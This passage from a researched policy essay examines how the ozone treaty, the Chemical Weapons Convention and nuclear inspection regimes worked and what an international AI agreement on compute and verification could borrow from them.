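| First national bans to a global limit in force | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years |
| Global limit to the end of legal CFC production, apart from small exemptions | 1989 | 2010 | 21 years |
| End of legal production to expected recovery over Antarctica | 2010 | about 2066 | 56 years |

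It took 36 years to get from the first warning to the end of legal production, compared with 99 years for leaded petrol. The ozone layer will take more than 36 years to recover.

### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

The treaty's first limits were modest. Rich countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. They later had to freeze their use of halons, the related gases in fire extinguishers. Most of the treaty's strength came from its other rules.

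The Montreal Protocol would take effect only when at least 11 countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This meant that a small group of countries could not end up paying to cut their use while everyone else increased theirs. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also banned imports from those countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty also allowed for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but the members decided that customs officers could not enforce it.

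The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added a Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty also requires expert panels to review the science and technology at least every four years. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, organised the first panels in 1988. According to Andersen and colleagues, he published their findings without political censorship and put industry engineers on the technology panel, preferring those whose employers had already pledged to give up CFCs. When the panels report that faster cuts are possible, the members can tighten the limit on any listed chemical by a qualified majority vote. The new limit then binds every member without further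 ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. By 2016 the members had tightened limits in six rounds and adopted five amendments. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why every country joined. Each country would like the others to give up CFCs while it keeps its own. The trade rules make joining worthwhile only when enough countries belong. If there are few members, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once the main producers and customers have joined, an outsider cannot easily buy CFCs or sell its refrigerators, so joining becomes its best choice even if it cares nothing for ozone. The two-thirds threshold helped the treaty reach this tipping point. Barrett adds that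 the threat to restrict trade was credible because, if members had not carried it out, their own CFC factories would have closed and others would have opened abroad. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The American figures, which Barrett reprints from the EPA, complicate this story a little.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
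| All countries follow the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Only the United States does | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

The figures are in 1985 dollars. Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on the value placed on lives saved far in the future. On these estimates, the United States would have gained 65 times its costs even if no other country had acted, so it faced no dilemma. This would hold even if the benefits were overstated tenfold. Barrett's mechanism is needed to explain why countries with less to gain joined, such as those where dark skin protects most people from skin cancer, or where cheap refrigeration mattered more than a risk decades away.

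It may not be the whole explanation even there. Andersen and colleagues note that many of the factories using CFCs in developing countries belonged to multinational companies with headquarters in member states, or made goods for export to those states. These factories had a reason to stop using CFCs regardless of what their host government decided. Since the trade rules, the fund and the multinationals all encouraged the phase-out, nobody can say how much each contributed.

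The treaty did make exceptions for users with enough influence. Rich countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, by 2005, but the members allowed exemptions where its absence would cause "significant market disruption", and American strawberry growers kept using it until 2016. The treaty still does not cover nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser and also destroys ozone.

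### DuPont and the substitutes

In a popular version of the story, DuPont invented replacements for CFCs, saw more profit in them than in an old product whose patents had expired, and then dropped its opposition to a ban. Sceptics of ozone science went further and claimed that the producers had made up the problem to sell the replacements.

DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1980, because they would cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and said it would need about five years. In early March 1988, nearly six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica and that CFCs had caused the Antarctic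 hole. Within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had promised in 1975 to do so if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and had spent the thirteen years since disputing what counted as reputable.

Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), concludes from this sequence that regulation led to the substitutes. That seems right about products on the market, but negotiators in 1987 already had some information about possible substitutes. An international team of experts convened by the EPA had identified replacement chemicals that year and estimated that they would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A household refrigerator's cooling circuit holds less than half a kilogram, so even at five times the price, the new coolant would have added about three dollars to the cost of the appliance.

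DuPont's chemicals turned out to be a small part of the solution. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15% of the former uses switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacement gases that contain no chlorine. The other 85% went to different methods, better containment, or doing without. In January 1988, for example, the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent from citrus peel. AT&T was among the country's largest emitters, and campaigners had just published a list of them, so it had a strong reason to look for an alternative. Neither DuPont nor the negotiators could have known in advance how many customers would find their own alternatives.

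So governments knew in 1987 that substitutes were possible and affordable, and the expectation of a binding limit led companies to develop them. That expectation would not have produced a substitute for a function that no other method could perform. DuPont also had an easier choice than the Ethyl Corporation, whose main product was lead additives for petrol. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it could sell the same customers something else.

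### An illegal source that air samples exposed

By 2010 no country was supposed to be making CFC-11. Chemists can check this from a distance, because the amount in the air changes only by what people emit and what the stratosphere destroys. If *C* is the quantity in the atmosphere, *E* the yearly emissions and *τ* the gas's lifetime, then

dC/dt = E − C/τ

A laboratory that measures *C* every week and knows *τ* can solve for *E* without asking anyone what their factories produce.

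In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had declined steadily until 2012, and then the decline slowed by half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. A change in stratospheric circulation or faster leaks from demolished buildings could have produced part of the effect. But the difference in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north, and the extra CFC-11 reached Mauna Loa in Hawaii together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

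Matthew Rigby and colleagues located the source of much of the global rise a year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, had recorded spikes in the gas. The team ran weather models backwards and traced the spikes mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the remainder with confidence, because large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect such plumes.

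The air samples could not show who was using the gas or why, but in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found out by contacting Chinese makers of insulating foam. Eighteen of them said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. China inspected factories and seized stocks. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that by 2019 emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. Cheating on this scale had gone on for roughly five years before anyone published evidence of it, and it stopped within about two years of publication.

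The method works only where someone keeps measuring. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026 discussed a similar gap for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants release as a by-product. Observed levels are higher than declared emissions can explain. The members asked for more analysis but could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that lack them, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

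### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Estimates of what the Montreal Protocol achieved come from models of a world without it. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, 2009). In the simulation, 17% of the ozone was gone by 2020 and two thirds by 2065. Paul Young and colleagues also modelled the damage to plants (*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, 2021). They found about 2.5°C of extra warming by the end of the century, mostly because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and partly because injured plants would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

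These results show how dangerous uncontrolled growth would have been. They probably overstate what the treaty alone prevented, because they are based on the assumption that governments and companies would have carried on unchanged for decades even as people got sunburnt.

The phase-out is nearly complete, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of the controlled substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. American scientists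 who reported on the 2025 hole that November still expected recovery later this century. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026) ozone bulletin. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. Steinbrecht (2026) finds that the slow decline in ozone-depleting chemicals has had little influence on year-to-year swings in ozone. Newman said that the 2026 hole would still have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

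An exemption in the treaty may delay recovery. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that such use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, whereas the WMO's figures give 2040 for the same part of the world. The two must define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

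### Why greenhouse gases were harder

Governments tried to repeat the success with the gases that warm the climate. They agreed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for rich countries, in 1997. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in *Warming the World* (2000) that the protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later research has put the damage from warming much higher, and clean energy has become far cheaper, so these numbers are a poor guide to policy now. But they help explain why the United States never ratified the protocol, whereas the EPA had estimated that joining the agreement on CFCs would bring the country benefits far greater than the costs.

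Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and replacing them required far more than switching coolants. Trade rules were also much harder to write, because nearly all traded goods took fossil energy to make. The members of the ozone treaty had already found it impractical to restrict goods made with CFCs, a far smaller category.

Global greenhouse gas emissions were still about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the UNEP report described in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit ended without its usual political decision for the first time since 2009. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* reports that the United States had left the Paris Agreement and sent no delegation.

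HFCs are evidence against blaming the climate treaties' design for slow progress on carbon dioxide. They do little harm to ozone but are potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members of the ozone treaty agreed in Kigali to cut them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members met their first targets. HFCs cause the same harm as carbon dioxide, and most of the governments involved are the same, but HFCs have only a few industrial uses and there are workable alternatives. The ozone treaty also had an existing fund and experienced officials, so these differences may not fully explain its progress, but no fund of that size could have replaced the world's power stations.

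The sums are tiny by the standards of climate policy. In Kigali the members agreed on $695 million for poorer countries for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous three-year total as a record $965 million and cites an EIA estimate that the work needs at least $1.23 billion. The text that the climate summit rejected put the cost of adapting to warming in developing countries at $305 billion a year.

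### What an AI treaty could borrow

Of the ozone treaty's features, its procedure for tightening limits would transfer most easily to AI. Governments could agree on weak rules while the evidence is disputed, appoint independent panels to review it, and let a qualified majority strengthen the rules without a new round of ratification. Large countries accepted this in 1987 partly because the original voting rule gave weight to consumption, so small users could not outvote big ones. The United States and China would presumably want similar protection. Assessments would also have to be more frequent. A four-year interval suited a gas that lasts a century, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

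Measurement is a bigger obstacle to an AI treaty. CFCs from every factory mix in the same atmosphere, where a few dozen stations can detect them even if a government lies about its production. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to measure, and copying its weights is even harder to detect. Inspectors would have to count chips, measure electricity use or test the models themselves, and most of this requires the cooperation of the people being inspected.

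An AI agreement would also need a way to measure danger. Chemists can state how much ozone a kilogram of CFC-12 destroys, and that amount does not change from year to year. Training compute can also be measured, but algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a limit that was safe when governments signed it could later allow dangerous systems.

Trade measures look more promising, since few companies can make the most advanced chips and members could refuse to supply outsiders. By Barrett's argument, these measures would work only if a country lost more from being excluded than it gained by staying out. For CFCs the gain was cheap coolant, and the loss of export markets easily outweighed it. A government that expects AI to give it a military or economic lead might accept a very large loss of trade. It might also already have copies of the models. An embargo would then limit how many it could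 run and how quickly it could train new ones, but would not take them away.

A country that left the ozone treaty would face the trade rules as an outsider, and it would have little to go back to because its factories had converted to other chemicals. A country that left an AI treaty would still have its engineers and stored model weights, and if it had kept its data centres it could resume training quickly. To make withdrawal as difficult, an AI treaty would have to change what countries physically own, which is much more to ask than a promise not to train.

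Substitutes are the weakest part of the comparison. No single substance replaced CFCs. Users switched one application at a time, starting with hairspray, and the same approach could work for some uses of AI. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, can use a narrow system that does nothing else. But a coolant could still cool after chemists removed the chlorine, whereas a model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful and dangerous because of the same skill. DuPont also gave up only a small part of its business and sold its customers the replacement. A company that sells only general-purpose AI, even one that asks for regulation, would have to give up its main product.

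## Chemical weapons: a ban that took most of a century and is still broken

Lead and CFCs caused harm as a side effect of products that people wanted. Chemical weapons, which kill or injure by poisoning, have few users apart from armies and assassins, so ordinary consumers had nothing to give up under a ban. Even so, a treaty against owning poison gas came into force only 98 years after the first joint promise about it, largely because governments did not want to disarm before their enemies did.

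### What each agreement forbade

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to join them, arguing that gas was no crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that the delegates had not banned gas released from canisters, and that Germany exploited the gap. The gap can't have mattered much, though, because both sides were soon firing gas shells. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, puts the deaths from gas in the First World War at nearly 100,000.

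Diplomats returned to the subject in 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The same chemicals and factories served both war and ordinary industry, which arms controllers now call the dual-use problem. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the diplomats realised that they could not legally restrict any other activity connected with gas until they had banned its use worldwide. On 17 June, after six weeks of talks, they agreed the Geneva Protocol. Only 26 of the 44 delegations had the authority to sign, as The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) records.

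| Agreement | What it forbade | What it left lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Firing projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, in wars between members | Gas from cylinders; making and storing any gas weapon |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical or bacteriological weapons in war | Developing, making and storing them; for many members, using them in retaliation or against non-members |
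| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, owning, transferring or using chemical weapons, even in retaliation | Peaceful chemistry; small amounts for research into protection; tear gas for policing |

Every major power could lawfully own chemical weapons throughout the Second World War, and most did, so the common claim that the world outlawed them in 1925 is wrong. The Geneva Protocol signed that year had no inspectors and did not cover civil wars. So many members reserved the right to retaliate that NTI, an American research group on weapons of mass destruction, describes it as in effect a no-first-use agreement. Japan ratified it only in 1970, and the United States only in 1975.

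Governments banned the possession of biological weapons in 1972, but talks on chemical weapons went on for another twenty years, mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. Mikhail Gorbachev's government dropped that objection in 1987. By then, Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers had shown how little the Geneva Protocol could do. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997.

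### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers during the Second World War, but neither side used gas on European battlefields except in a few isolated incidents. That is surprising after the gas warfare of 1915 to 1918, and historians disagree about the reason.

The choice of victims closely fits the idea that fear of retaliation deters chemical attacks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China from 1937, and Iraq used it against Iranian troops from 1983 and against its own Kurdish citizens in 1988. None of these victims could retaliate with chemical weapons when the attacks began. Japan did not use gas on the same scale against American troops, who could have retaliated. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Scharre and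 Lamberth conclude that the expectation of reprisal restrains armies in wartime and that international disapproval has little effect.

Fear of retaliation did not protect cities from bombing. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to do the same to Germany, but German crews hit central London by mistake in 1940, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended. Fear of retaliation also does not explain American behaviour in 1945. Japan could do little to the United States by then, and American planners had studied using gas against soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, but the United States never used it.

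Armies may have refrained from using gas because it had little value against well-equipped troops. It caused roughly one in a hundred of the military deaths in the First World War, it depended on the weather, and a soldier with a good mask could survive it. Scharre and Lamberth observe that forcing an enemy to wear masks still gives some advantage, because soldiers in masks see badly, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. Gas was much more useful against unprotected troops. Iraq kept using it for five years against Iranian infantry, many of whom had poor protection or none, so its commanders evidently thought it worked. Explaining restraint by gas's limited usefulness therefore predicts almost the same victims as explaining it by fear of retaliation.

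The political scientist Jeffrey Legro looked instead at the armies. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) he compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to limit all three before the war and had reason to fear retaliation for each, yet only the restraint on gas lasted. He argues that navies and air forces had built their plans around submarines and bombers, whereas most army officers disliked gas and had neglected it. Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, but had little of it ready. By 1944 both sides had large stocks, so lack of preparation explains the restraint early in the war better than in its last years.

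Richard Price, also a political scientist, asks why the officers had neglected gas. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) he argues that the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed, because it set gas apart as a special kind of weapon before any army had it. Anyone who used gas afterwards had to justify it in a way that nobody had to justify artillery. Price also thinks the taboo applied mainly between countries that regarded each other as civilised, which would explain the use of gas in Ethiopia without reference to retaliation. Japan concealed its use of gas in China, and Iraq denied its own for years, as one would expect of governments breaking a taboo. But they could equally have been trying to avoid reprisals or sanctions.

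Records of leaders' decisions offer less evidence that the taboo restrained them. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on German cities and told them that moral objections were absurd. They advised against it because they expected Germany to retaliate and doubted that gas would be decisive. Iran's conduct in the 1980s looks more like moral restraint, since its leaders called gas contrary to Islam and there is no conclusive evidence that it answered Iraq's gas attacks with its own. But Iran also had no usable stock for most of the war. After UN experts confirmed Iraq's attacks in 1984, the Security Council imposed no sanctions and Iraq kept using gas.

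The rule against gas was also simpler than the rules on bombing. Agreements on submarines and bombers permitted some attacks and forbade others, and crews found the distinction impossible to keep in practice. A complete ban on gas required no such distinction. Scharre and Lamberth find that in other cases, too, complete bans have lasted better than rules about particular circumstances. A simple rule does not create the wish to hold back, but it stops small violations from gradually becoming normal, which is how the restraint on bombing broke down. Fear of retaliation is still the best single explanation for the restraint on gas, because it accounts for the exceptions. That fear probably worked as well as it did because the rule was clear and few generals were eager to use gas.

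### Checking an industry that makes ordinary chemicals

The Convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of the plants they visit make things like plastics, dyes and medicines, which the Convention allows. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and amounts that suit that purpose. Because this definition is based on intent, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

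Inspectors cannot see intent, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare the plants that handle significant amounts of these chemicals, along with thousands of other plants that make organic chemicals and could in principle switch to more dangerous ones. The OPCW (2025) gives the following figures for 2024.

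| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

The OPCW concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals. It carried out 200 inspections in 2024; before the pandemic it carried out 241 a year. At the 2024 rate it would need 25 years to visit every site once. Inspectors took samples for analysis on only six of the 2024 visits. They recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance but asked for better declarations after 108 visits.

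Trade records are in worse condition. Governments declared 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members in 2023, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them. Most are presumably clerical errors, but a theft or secret diversion would produce the same kind of mismatch and be hard to notice among hundreds of others.

The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events at which inspectors check what a government has declared. A government that wanted to cheat would do it somewhere it had not declared, so the Convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which any member can demand that inspectors go to any place in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.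 The inspected government may still protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers.

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) adds that nobody has requested a formal investigation of alleged use either, a separate procedure under the Convention. Members have still suspected violations. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran of them in the Convention's early years but never asked for an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources and may face an inspection demand in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim innocence. Members have preferred improvised missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria,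 Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how a government with something to hide would respond to an actual inspection.

### What the Convention has achieved

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category. The United States finished last, 11 years after the Convention's final deadline. Members also destroyed 74 of their 97 declared weapons factories and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. No earlier treaty had eliminated a whole class of weapons under inspection on anything like this scale.

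Older chemical weapons are still in the ground, including some that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945. The OPCW reports that Japan had destroyed 118,620 of about 153,700 declared items by the end of 2024. Japan has missed its deadline for destroying them four times and may miss the current one in 2027, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

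Syria is the clearest case of a member that kept and used chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with nerve agent into suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), though some counts are lower. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The attacks continued, and in 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the organisation's first such formal finding against a member.

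OPCW experts had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They raised 26 problems with it, Syria amended it 20 times, and 19 problems were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026 and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, although the Syrian Network for Human Rights points out that 19 of the 26 problems were still unresolved at the end of June. So inspectors could tell from documents and samples that Syria was hiding something, but could not find out where until the government changed.

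Bombing did not solve the problem either. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck three Syrian sites after a gas attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead, and questions one of the targets. If the bombs that inspectors found in 2026 date from before the strikes, the strikes missed them. Strikes can destroy chemical weapons factories, but a government can store finished weapons in almost any building.

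Other violations have been poisonings of individuals. In 2017 assassins used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also called it highly likely that Russia had poisoned Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin not on any of the schedules. Russia denies all of this. Members added the Salisbury type of nerve agent to Schedule 1 in 2019, but using either poison for murder was illegal regardless of the schedules, because the treaty defines chemical weapons by intent.

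The allegations from Ukraine mostly concern tear gas, which police may use on crowds but soldiers may not use in war. In 2024 two laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW published the result but had no mandate to identify who was responsible. In November 2026 the British government endorsed a Ukrainian investigation that blamed Russian forces, and asked for the OPCW to make its own finding (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The ban on tear gas in war matters because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell which gas they are breathing, and an exception for milder gases would give up the clear rule that helped keep gas off the battlefield in the 1940s.

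In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General called the growing number of allegations a great concern and reminded members that his staff cannot open an investigation on their own (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). In March 2026 he told them that the whole framework of arms control remained under pressure (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). In its November statement, Britain said the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the Convention. It also mentioned reports of systematic use in Sudan, which nobody has independently confirmed.

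Chemical weapons are therefore partly contained. The huge declared arsenals no longer exist, and the known violators are a handful of the 193 members, plus some outsiders. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Knowledge of how to make the weapons is permanent and has spread beyond governments. OPCW investigators concluded that the Islamic State group fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. But a small group with some gas shells cannot do as much harm as an army with thousands of tonnes could, and the Convention has removed most of that larger danger.

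### The Convention as a model for limits on compute

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use the Convention as one of their models for a "pause button" that would stop anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of compute. They compare compute to the ordinary chemicals that people can make into weapons. Governments would register every advanced chip, declare their data centres and accept audits, and any member could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected of exceeding the limit.

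The proposal places more confidence in the OPCW's example than the record supports. Al Ramiah and colleagues believe that the Convention's many layers of checks make it difficult to keep a secret weapons programme, but Syria kept weapons hidden for more than a decade while under closer scrutiny than any other member. They count challenge inspections among the Convention's strengths, though no country has ever asked for one. They acknowledge that the system struggles with powerful or uncooperative governments, and in part they propose to address this by building enforcement into the hardware, so that a chip would stop working if its owner broke the rules. The Convention has no equivalent. If such chips worked, an AI agreement would depend much less on inspectors, but engineers have not yet shown that the chips could withstand a determined government.

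Compute limits would also go further than the Convention's rules for the chemical industry. A company may make as much phosgene as it likes for plastics, provided that it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023. A compute limit would restrict computing power itself, even for companies with entirely peaceful aims. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent, because it capped what factories could produce. The OPCW is a better precedent for a milder agreement, under which governments would declare large data centres and admit inspectors without limiting what anyone trained.

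AI would need different inspections from chemical weapons. A chemical sample can show that a forbidden substance is present without revealing much about the rest of a factory. The host of a challenge inspection may log off its computers because they have little to do with the chemistry. In a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the computers, which hold the owner's most valuable secrets. A definition based on intent also would not help much with accidents or loss of control, since a developer can build a dangerous system while intending only to sell a useful one.

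The more basic objection is that governments gave up gas because it was of little use to them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with earlier weapons on eight points and rates AI the hardest to control on every one. Dasdan argues that chemical weapons were unreliable and often worse than the conventional weapons armies could use instead, whereas AI promises both military and economic advantages and has no substitute. The ratings are his own judgements in a preliminary working paper, and some are too pessimistic. For example, he treats AI as unobservable because it is software, although training the largest models takes enormous data centres.

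His argument about military value is stronger. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because they are so effective. The great powers that gave up gas in the 1990s also had nuclear or powerful conventional forces to deter an attack, so they lost little security. The chemical industry's main American trade association supported the Convention, since weapons were a negligible part of its members' business. AI companies and armed forces have no comparable reason to accept a ban.

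The objection is strongest against general limits on AI. Scharre and Lamberth think a promise of "no AI" would be as impractical as a promise in the 1890s not to industrialise, because nobody could say where AI begins and armies will use it even for routine maintenance. They think agreements on particular military uses are more realistic, if those uses are especially dangerous and governments can describe them in a simple rule. The Convention supports this view, since it banned one use of chemistry and left the rest of the industry alone.

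How much a government values advanced AI also depends on whether it expects to stay in control of it. At the Battle of Loos in September 1915, British gas drifted back over British trenches. This unpredictability was one reason officers disliked gas, though their armies kept using it. If leaders believed that a very capable AI system would endanger whoever built it, they would have a selfish reason to hold back. Dasdan makes the same argument but admits that it works only if leaders take the danger seriously, and he expects the fear of falling behind to outweigh that concern.

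## Nuclear weapons programmes: inspecting facilities and bombing them

Most states with nuclear weapons have found them too useful to give up, unlike chemical weapons. But far fewer states have nuclear weapons than politicians once feared, partly because the fissile material for them is very hard to make.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

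The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the plants that make material for nuclear weapons are usually large and few, work slowly, and are hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a much smaller job, which a government could do quickly at any of its military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material.

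Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, distinguish sharply between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. The distinction is clear for a country that imports its fuel but much less so for one that enriches its own, because enriching uranium to 4% takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and the same centrifuges can do the rest.

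### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

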